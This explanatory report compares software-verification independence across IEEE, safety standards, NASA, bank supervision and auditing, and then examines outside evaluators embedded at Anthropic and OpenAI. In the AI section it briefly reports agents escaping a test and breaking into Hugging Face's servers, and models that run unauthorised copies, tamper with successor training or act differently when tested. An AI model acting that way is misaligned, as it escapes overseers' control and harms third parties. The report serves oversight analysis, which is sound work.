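An annex to IEEE's 2004 edition describes the five most common arrangements and grades the independence of each as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
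| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In the classical form, an organisation separate from the developers checks the software. The customer usually hires another company to do this, but the National Academies committee gave an example from inside the US Navy, where one laboratory wrote software for the Trident submarine programme and another checked it. Both IEEE and the committee describe a close working relationship between the checkers and the developers, so that the developers can act on the findings quickly.

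In the modified form, the customer puts one company in charge of the whole system, and that company hires both the checkers and other developers. IEEE lowers the grade for managerial independence because the checkers report to a company that does some or all of the development itself.

Integrated checkers work alongside the developers, read unfinished work and comment on it in the developers' own reviews. They have separate managers and a separate budget, but daily contact may lead them to adopt the developers' view of the problem, so their technical independence is conditional.

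Internal checkers work for the developer but preferably don't help build the software they check. They may share the developers' assumptions and feel pressure from colleagues, and the development group controls their budget. But they already know the system.

An embedded verification team also belongs to the developer, but its job is narrower. It checks that the developers follow their own procedures, and isn't asked to question the design or run separate tests. In AI, "embedded" has recently come to mean almost the opposite, since embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company.

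The pump tester falls between the last two forms. She runs her own tests, which an embedded team would not do, but she reports to the head of the release team and follows that team's test plan.

IEEE doesn't define how much independence counts as "conditional", and its explanations don't always fit its grades. It gives internal checkers conditional financial independence even though the developers control their money. The committee thought internal checkers had no true financial independence, at least from the customer's point of view. The table is more useful for showing which protections are weak than for measuring independence.

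The two authorities also disagree about the modified form. IEEE grades the modified form's financial independence as rigorous because the checkers have a separate budget. The committee objected that the checkers get their money and instructions from the same part of the lead company as the developers do. It concluded that the checkers lacked complete technical and managerial independence, although their contract preserved some of each.

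The committee's view seems more realistic, since the lead company still decides how large that budget is. The difference matters in practice for the Space Shuttle, because the committee classed the outside checking of its software as modified independence. Under IEEE's table, those checkers would count as financially independent of the people who paid them.

The table dates from 2004. IEEE (2012) kept an annex that defines independent verification and validation, but IEEE mentions neither the five forms nor their grades in its public description of the current edition. A company that wants to write one of these forms into a contract should check the annex of the edition it has to follow.

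### How safety standards match separation to harm

According to IEEE's 2004 edition, regulations generally require the classical form at integrity level 4, the highest, where an error could kill people or destroy a mission. The modified form suits level 3. Other standards have their own scales. DO-178C has one for aircraft software, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

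| Potential harm | DO-178C: objectives met with independence | IEC 61508: who assesses safety | ISO 26262: who assesses safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Level D: 2 of 26 | SIL 1: independent person | ASIL A: no requirement |
| Second | Level C: 5 of 62 | SIL 2: independent person or department | ASIL B: I0 |
| Third | Level B: 18 of 69 | SIL 3: independent department or organisation | ASIL C: I2 |
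| Highest | Level A: 30 of 71 | SIL 4: independent organisation | ASIL D: I3 |

The rows show the order within each standard and don't line up exactly across standards.

DO-178C lists objectives, such as showing that the code meets its requirements, and the developer must meet some of them "with independence". For verification, this means only that the person who checks an item did not write it, so a colleague on the same team can qualify. For quality assurance, the checker also needs the authority to make sure that problems are corrected. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aviation software, counts 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives requiring independence at levels A, B, C and D. Each count is three higher than in the table, perhaps because the company includes a group of three objectives that apply at every level.

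As the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, IEC 61508 increases the assessor's distance from the work instead of the number of tasks. At SIL 1, the lowest level, the assessor can be anyone who took no part in the work under assessment and isn't responsible for it. At SIL 4, the assessor must belong to an organisation with separate management and resources. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice depends on the project. A design that is new to the company, unusually complex or based on unfamiliar technology calls for the more distant assessor. The standard allows a large company to use one of its own parts as the independent organisation if that part's management and resources are separate enough, while a small firm may have to go outside even to find an independent person.

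ISO 26262 defines its levels of independence more concretely:

- I0 recommends the check and requires a different person to do it if the company goes ahead.
- I1 makes the check by a different person compulsory.
- I2 requires someone from another team, who doesn't report to the same immediate boss.
- I3 requires someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority over the release.

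I3 comes close to the managerial and financial independence in the IEEE's definition, but the assessor can still work for the carmaker. None of the three standards routinely requires an outside company, even where a failure could kill many people. In aviation, a regulator provides a further outside check.

Suppose the pump company has to classify its pump under IEEE's example scheme, which sets a level based on the consequence of an error and the likelihood of the conditions that lead to it. A repeated dose could kill a patient, so the consequence is catastrophic. The scheme gives level 4 or 3 if power cuts are "occasional", and level 3 if they are "infrequent". The pump would therefore need classical or modified checking, both of which require a separate organisation.

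IEC 61508 has a similar scale for work such as hazard analysis, based on how many people might be hurt. Where a failure could kill one person, a familiar design needs only an independent person, while a new or complex design needs an independent department. A programmer from the company's heart monitor division might qualify. IEEE's scheme requires a more independent assessor for the pump because its top grade already covers a single death, while IEC's scale has to leave room for accidents that kill very many people. In practice, medical device rules would apply to the pump, but the example shows that standards differ in what they mean by "high risk".

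Development pressure can also influence the classification. If the company decided that a double dose would cause severe illness but not death, the consequence would be "marginal" under IEEE's scheme. With infrequent power cuts, the pump would then drop to level 1, which would remove the case for an outside assessor before any assessor had seen the pump.

In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon (2018) observed that the standard relies fundamentally on a separate safety process, which sets the software level. That process can underrate a hazard. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly. ISO 26262 guards against this kind of error by requiring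 I3 for the review of the hazard analysis, whatever the vehicle's eventual grade. Other standards would do well to copy that rule, since underrating a hazard reduces all the checking that follows.

### Late findings and long disputes

The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. The committee gave no figures, and a separate team can still find errors earlier overall, as in the trial by Arthur and colleagues. But a late finding takes more work to act on, because the developers have by then built more on top of the fault.

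According to Easterbrook, analysts spend some weeks studying a draft before they send back comments, and the developers keep working throughout. By the time the comments arrive, the draft may have changed so much that they no longer apply. Analysts at NASA found contradictions in the Space Station's requirements and planned to check next whether the requirements matched the ways the equipment could fail. They postponed this check after learning that the developers were substantially rewriting that section.

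Easterbrook also gives an invented example in which an analyst uses a formal model to find an inconsistency and files a report. When a new draft of the requirements appears three months later, the analyst has to update the model, run it again and confirm the repair before closing the report. A later change to another part of the document could bring the fault back, so in principle the analyst should repeat this work for every new draft. Maintaining a separate model takes so much effort that analysts may wait until the requirements have settled, by which time developers are more reluctant to change them.

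The analyst could phone the developer instead, and Easterbrook notes that people settle many minor problems this way. A call is much quicker but leaves no record. If either of them moves to another job, nobody else will know that there was a fault or why the text changed.

Disagreements take even longer. At NASA, a disputed finding could go from the analysts to their manager, then to a board that controlled changes to the software, and then to more senior committees. Easterbrook warned that each stage could cause a delay of several months, intentionally or not. Three delays of two months each would add half a year, whereas the pump company planned to release its product in six days.

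The checkers also start such a dispute at a disadvantage. They have to explain a technical risk to senior managers who, at NASA, often had little or no experience of software engineering, while the other side need only argue that the repair costs money. Easterbrook thought the checkers needed a champion inside the customer's organisation. A more distant assessor may be freer to object but less likely to know whom to persuade.

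### The cost of learning the system twice

A separate assessor has to learn what the developers already know. In *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, Whitman and Starn describe how NASA's specialist checkers in Fairmont do this for Artemis, the programme to return people to the Moon. About 100 staff cover software from six development efforts, including the rocket, the crew capsule, the landers and mission control. They have spent years, in some cases decades, learning how these systems work.

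They also built a combined simulation of the rocket, capsule and launch site that runs the real flight and ground software. They can introduce a fault in one system and see how the others respond. Different organisations develop these systems, so testing them together can be difficult or impossible elsewhere. The simulator gives the checkers considerable technical independence, but independent testing takes so many resources that they reserve it for selected high-risk cases.

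Whitman and Starn acknowledge that the team can't check everything. It rations its effort by estimating two quantities for each function of the spacecraft. The target confidence is higher if a failure would be serious and software plays a large part. The inherent confidence is what the team would have without doing any analysis, and depends on things like the complexity of the function and the quality of the developer's practices. The difference between them determines how much checking the function gets:

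required confidence = target confidence − inherent confidence

If the target for an abort system is 0.9 and the inherent confidence is 0.6, the checkers have to supply the remaining 0.3. If they thought the developer good enough to justify 0.9, they would not analyze that system. These numbers are illustrative. Whitman and Starn stress that this confidence is partly subjective and isn't the probability that the software works.

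The method directs scarce staff towards the worst risks, but it makes the amount of checking depend on the checkers' opinion of the developer. A careful developer with one serious blind spot could earn a high score and so escape the check that would have found it. The team can reduce this danger by occasionally examining a function that the scores would allow it to skip. Whitman and Starn work for a NASA contractor and describe their own programme, so their favourable view of the results needs outside confirmation.

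The cost of a second team varies by project. Easterbrook put NASA's independent checking at typically a few percent of development cost, a much smaller share than on Page's small satellite projects. The share may be smaller on large projects because they spread the cost of learning the system over much more software.

Assessors need access to a system to learn it. Easterbrook observed that developers see meetings with assessors as overhead that interferes with their deadlines. Developers may also hold back early drafts for fear that a long list of reported problems will make them look bad to the customer. Assessors therefore tend to get material late, which further delays their findings.

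Access is even harder to secure when the customer buys a finished service. SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing the Artemis lunar landers under contracts that, according to NASA OIG, give NASA varying degrees of insight and oversight. A customer with this kind of contract has to negotiate much of its access before anyone knows where the faults will be. If the contract doesn't entitle the customer to see a component's test records, the customer's assessor may not be able to see them either.

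NASA funds its checkers separately from the projects and limits how far a project can reduce their work. Under *SWE-223*, part of the agency's software handbook, a project that wants less checking than required must explain what would go unchecked and why that is safe. An advisory board reviews the request, and the agency's head of safety decides. These rules don't prevent analysts from contacting developers directly.

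The same guidance makes the Fairmont centre the only provider of these checks. A sole provider can keep its knowledge of a spacecraft from one mission to the next, and NASA would lose that knowledge if it hired a new contractor every few years. But the provider's staff may follow the same programme for most of their careers, and people who work together for that long can become too sympathetic to each other.

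### Bank examiners and the danger of closeness

The National Academies committee warned that a team working alongside the developers could approve a faulty group decision without realising it. In a stronger version of this problem, which economists call capture, an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Some of the best-known evidence comes from bank supervision, because American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks.

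After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Staff interviewed for Beim's confidential 2009 report, which a government inquiry later made public, described excessive deference to the banks and a culture that discouraged disagreement. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one of them said.

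The banks did not employ these examiners, set their pay or write their appraisals. In IEEE's terms, they were closest to the integrated form, with rigorous managerial and financial independence, yet some of their colleagues thought they had been captured. Such independence may therefore not be enough for an assessor who spends every day with the people she assesses and needs their goodwill to get information.

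Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, and had no comparison group of examiners who worked from a distance. His interviewees also described two different problems. Some examiners deferred to the banks, and some kept quiet until they knew what their own bosses thought. Moving examiners out of the banks might help with the first problem but would do nothing about the second.

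The second problem may have persisted. Beim had recommended hiring experts willing to speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded many of their meetings. The New York Fed rejected her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

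Distance also hurt the New York Fed's supervision of JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on trades made by its Chief Investment Office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed's staff had noticed risks in that office years earlier but never did the examinations they had planned. One reason was that a reorganisation in 2011 had caused a significant loss of knowledge about the office. New examiners may be less deferential, but they also don't know what worried their predecessors.

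Smaller banks allow a better comparison. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank gets both kinds of examiner within a few years. In a 2014 paper, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The difference was related to how much weight supervisors gave to the local economy. State examiners may have had good reasons for the weight they gave it, but the finding shows that an overseer can share a bank's concerns without a corrupt motive.

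### How long an assessor should stay

Rotation, which means replacing assessors after a fixed period, is the usual protection against familiarity. A 2017 study of US government inspections of medical device plants, by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, gives it some support. When an inspector was visiting a plant for the first time, a bad result predicted later product recalls. The connection weakened as the same inspector returned, which suggests that repeat visitors noticed fewer problems or reported them differently.

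Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) reached a similar conclusion from nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. The researchers tried to account for other explanations, but the factories might have improved after the first visit, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

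Studies of financial auditors suggest the opposite. Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds (2002) compared American companies by how long they had kept the same audit firm. They found that accounts were of lower quality in the first two or three years than in years four to eight, with no decline after nine years or more. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client.

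New auditors know less about the company, so they may miss problems that an auditor familiar with it would catch. But companies in trouble are also more likely to change auditors, sometimes because the old one objected to their accounts. Some of the poor results in an auditor's early years may be due to the companies' troubles rather than the auditor's inexperience with them. These studies cast doubt on the claim that long relationships make audits worse, but they can't show what would happen if every company had to change firms on a fixed schedule.

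The results differ for individual auditors. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett (2006) found that in Australia, partners who had handled a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. In China, where partners must rotate, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first year. The departing partner probably knew that someone else would soon be looking through the files, and the successor had a fresh view.

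Replacing the person therefore seems safer than replacing the organisation. A new partner inherits the firm's records and can ask her predecessor what to look for, whereas a new firm has to start again. In 2003 the US General Accounting Office reported that large audit firms estimated a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones, because they would need time to learn the client's business. The firms had an interest in opposing compulsory changes of firm, but a study of Italy, which did require them, also found that incoming auditors worked unusually long hours.

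Software takes longer to learn than most factories, so short terms can be very wasteful. An assessor who needs a year to understand a system spends a third of a three-year term learning it, but only a sixth of a six-year term. If she needs two years, a three-year term leaves only one in which she is fully useful.

Staggering the terms preserves more knowledge at the same cost. Suppose the outside laboratory assigns six people to the pump company's products for three years each. If all six leave together, the new team starts with no experience of the pumps. If two leave each year, four people with at least a year's experience always remain, and the two newcomers can question what the others have stopped noticing. The laboratory could also bring in someone with no history at the company to review the most serious judgements, such as whether one repeated dose in 200 power cuts is acceptable.

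The research gives no reliable figure for how long an assessor's term should be. The studies cover banks, factories and company accounts, and none measured how quickly a software assessor learns a system or begins to defer to its developers. A company could collect some evidence itself by planting known faults and comparing how many its new and long-serving assessors find and how serious they judge them to be. If the new assessors miss most of the faults, the terms are probably too short. If the long-serving assessors find them but rate them as less serious than new assessors do, familiarity may be affecting their judgement, although experience might also have taught them which faults matter.

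## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An AI model can do damage before its release, because the company uses it internally first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had escaped from a test inside the company. Outside evaluators therefore have more reason to start before release than a laboratory testing an infusion pump, which can't harm a patient until it leaves the factory. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. These embedded evaluators have separate employers, and some have separate funding, but the companies choose them, limit what they can see and can remove material from their reports.

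### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

- A model with aims its developers didn't intend could do harm while only the company is using it. It might run copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
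- The danger depends on the company as well as the model. A test of the model alone won't reveal that the company's monitoring software misses some of the places where the model runs, or that staff respond badly to its alarms.
- Some models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. It wants evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

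Inside access may also help companies protect their secrets. A company that wants to prove its training doesn't encourage deception would have to reveal how it trains its models, which its rivals would like to know. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could read the confidential records and publish only the conclusion. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider could learn, but thinks specialists can make up for some of this by studying several companies, which would each have to let them in. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it stands to get some of the work, although the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument.

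Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simpler reason. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI company by company instead of model by model. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October it published the results of a similar test at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, but each lasted only a few weeks and covered one part of one company's precautions.

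### From a pledge in September to pilots in November

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Two of its three proposed steps need other companies or governments to cooperate. The other is to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Amodei committed Anthropic to it immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day.

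Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

1. The evaluator is independent and has full editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs it, does other significant business with it, or pays it according to what it finds.
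2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company can redact only to protect a short list of critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
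4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The company can withhold sensitive data that belongs to its customers or other third parties.

The first four conditions mostly concern managerial and financial independence, and the fifth concerns access. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of evaluation, so they stand to benefit from good terms. Many other signatories are academics, who have less to gain.

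Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

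OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning.

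METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to test versions of the model from different points in the run.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on a task. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to at least one model that is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and to the unedited reasoning that models write before they answer. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

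Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### How independent the evaluators are

The table sorts the main terms by the kind of independence they affect.

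| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical:** access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Less than METR's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Model versions and monitoring records from one training run | A few models, their reasoning and selected internal tests | The internal workings of models |
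| **Managerial:** who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI |
| **Managerial:** scope | Safety commitments, incidents, models and training | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Whether models subvert their controls | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training |
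| **Managerial:** publication and redaction | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | More limited rights than METR's | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information | One report, on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions | Some findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| **Managerial:** how it can end | Anthropic can withdraw access | Anthropic can stop paying | Ends after four months unless renewed | First phase covers one run | Ends after six weeks; both sides intend a second stage | Pilot, which OpenAI need not extend |
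| **Financial:** money and resources | METR's donors; free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | METR's donors; free use of models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Goodfire brings its own commercial platform |

In the IEEE's terms, METR and Transluce are closest to integrated checkers, who work alongside the developers. Their financial independence is fairly strong, though neither pays for the computing it uses. Their managerial independence is weaker because the companies decide what they can examine.

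METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. Intermetrics had a similar limit when it checked the Space Shuttle's software. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause, though readers still won't know what Transluce would have found with the access it was refused.

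OpenAI can also screen anyone Transluce sends, checking for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, since evaluators hold secrets that attackers want. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic, so it would help if evaluators could publish when a company rejects their staff, as well as when it refuses them access.

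The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. One of the main arguments for embedding was that models can be dangerous before their release, yet the public won't learn what Transluce finds in those models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is to receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. The committee can halt a release, so a private report to it could do more good than a public one, provided the directors act on it.

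Apollo Research has a different restriction. According to Mowshowitz, it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored an alarm, Apollo would have to find the record of the alarm or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the findings. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but checking a claim may reveal to OpenAI which subject an employee has been talking about.

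OpenAI approves a list of staff whom Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees. She said conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". She also said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

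OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, such a list has one advantage, because an employee on it can prove that she had permission to speak. But assessors need to hear from employees who have bad news, and an employee who isn't on the list can't raise it with them in confidence.

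Most critics mainly complain that OpenAI promised more access than it gave. Altman had spoken of employee-like access, but Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, since assessors can have deep access to some systems and none to others. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

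### Why Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the open letter appeared. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

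Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, so the arrangement is a case of "auditee pays". Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in the same announcement, saying that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither source existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Accenture has ties to Anthropic beyond payment. It was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. If it found a serious danger in Anthropic's models, it might have to explain to its clients why it had been using and recommending them. The open letter's first condition, which Accenture seems unable to meet, rules out evaluators with other significant business with the company. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month later, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they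 assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture as a whole is probably far too big to depend on Anthropic, just as Arthur Andersen was too big to depend on Enron. It would be more useful to know how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic.

There is still a case for including Accenture. It knows how large organisations use AI, which a research group such as METR may not. METR also examines some of the same subjects without payment, so it might expose an Accenture assessment that was too lenient, much as the repeat checks exposed false readings in Gujarat. This would work only if outsiders could compare the two sets of findings, and Accenture has more limited rights to publish than METR.

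### What METR could and couldn't report about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test of these arrangements so far. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could advance faster than the company's precautions.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models, which METR used mostly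 for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was very uncertain, and said that 1.3 times or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

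Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It disclosed this at the top of the report, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

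Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since evidence of what speeds up its research might help a less careful competitor do the same. But that evidence is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, and readers can't tell which consideration led to a particular redaction. They can see METR's conclusion and an index compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling, but they have to trust METR for the rest. METR itself noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

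One remedy would be for someone else to read the full version and say whether it supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it. A second evaluator, or the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, could also check it without revealing secrets.

Despite the redactions, METR published information that an outsider could not have discovered. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied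 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement wasn't false, but it replaced an estimate close to the threshold with a confident "not yet." METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used it to define dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July 2026 version of the policy sets the threshold at models improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

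METR's official view was more cautious. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The published index can't settle whether they had, because the interval around its main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could disagree publicly with Anthropic about the threshold, but it couldn't publish most of its reasons.

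### Criticisms of the evaluators

A few days after Amodei's pledge, the blogger SE Gyges wrote that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, objecting to METR's social ties, funding, size and lack of power (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The November report gives some evidence on these points that Gyges didn't have.

METR disclosed in an earlier report that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

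METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't remove bias, and the experiments with auditors and forensic experts suggest that METR's staff might underestimate their own. However, METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

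These verdicts make it hard to dismiss METR's assessments as favours to friends, but they don't show whether a team of strangers would have been harsher. METR could reduce that doubt by keeping people with close friends at a company off the team that assesses it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which also seems a good idea.

The financial objection concerns donors who own part of Anthropic. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split from in 2023. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects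 the donors meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It lists many other supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The rule about employees doesn't by itself cover a donor who owns shares in an AI company. But with this many supporters, it matters more whether any one of them gives so much that METR couldn't do without the money. A donor may also have conflicting interests, since someone who gives because she fears AI may prefer an alarming report even if it lowers the value of her shares.

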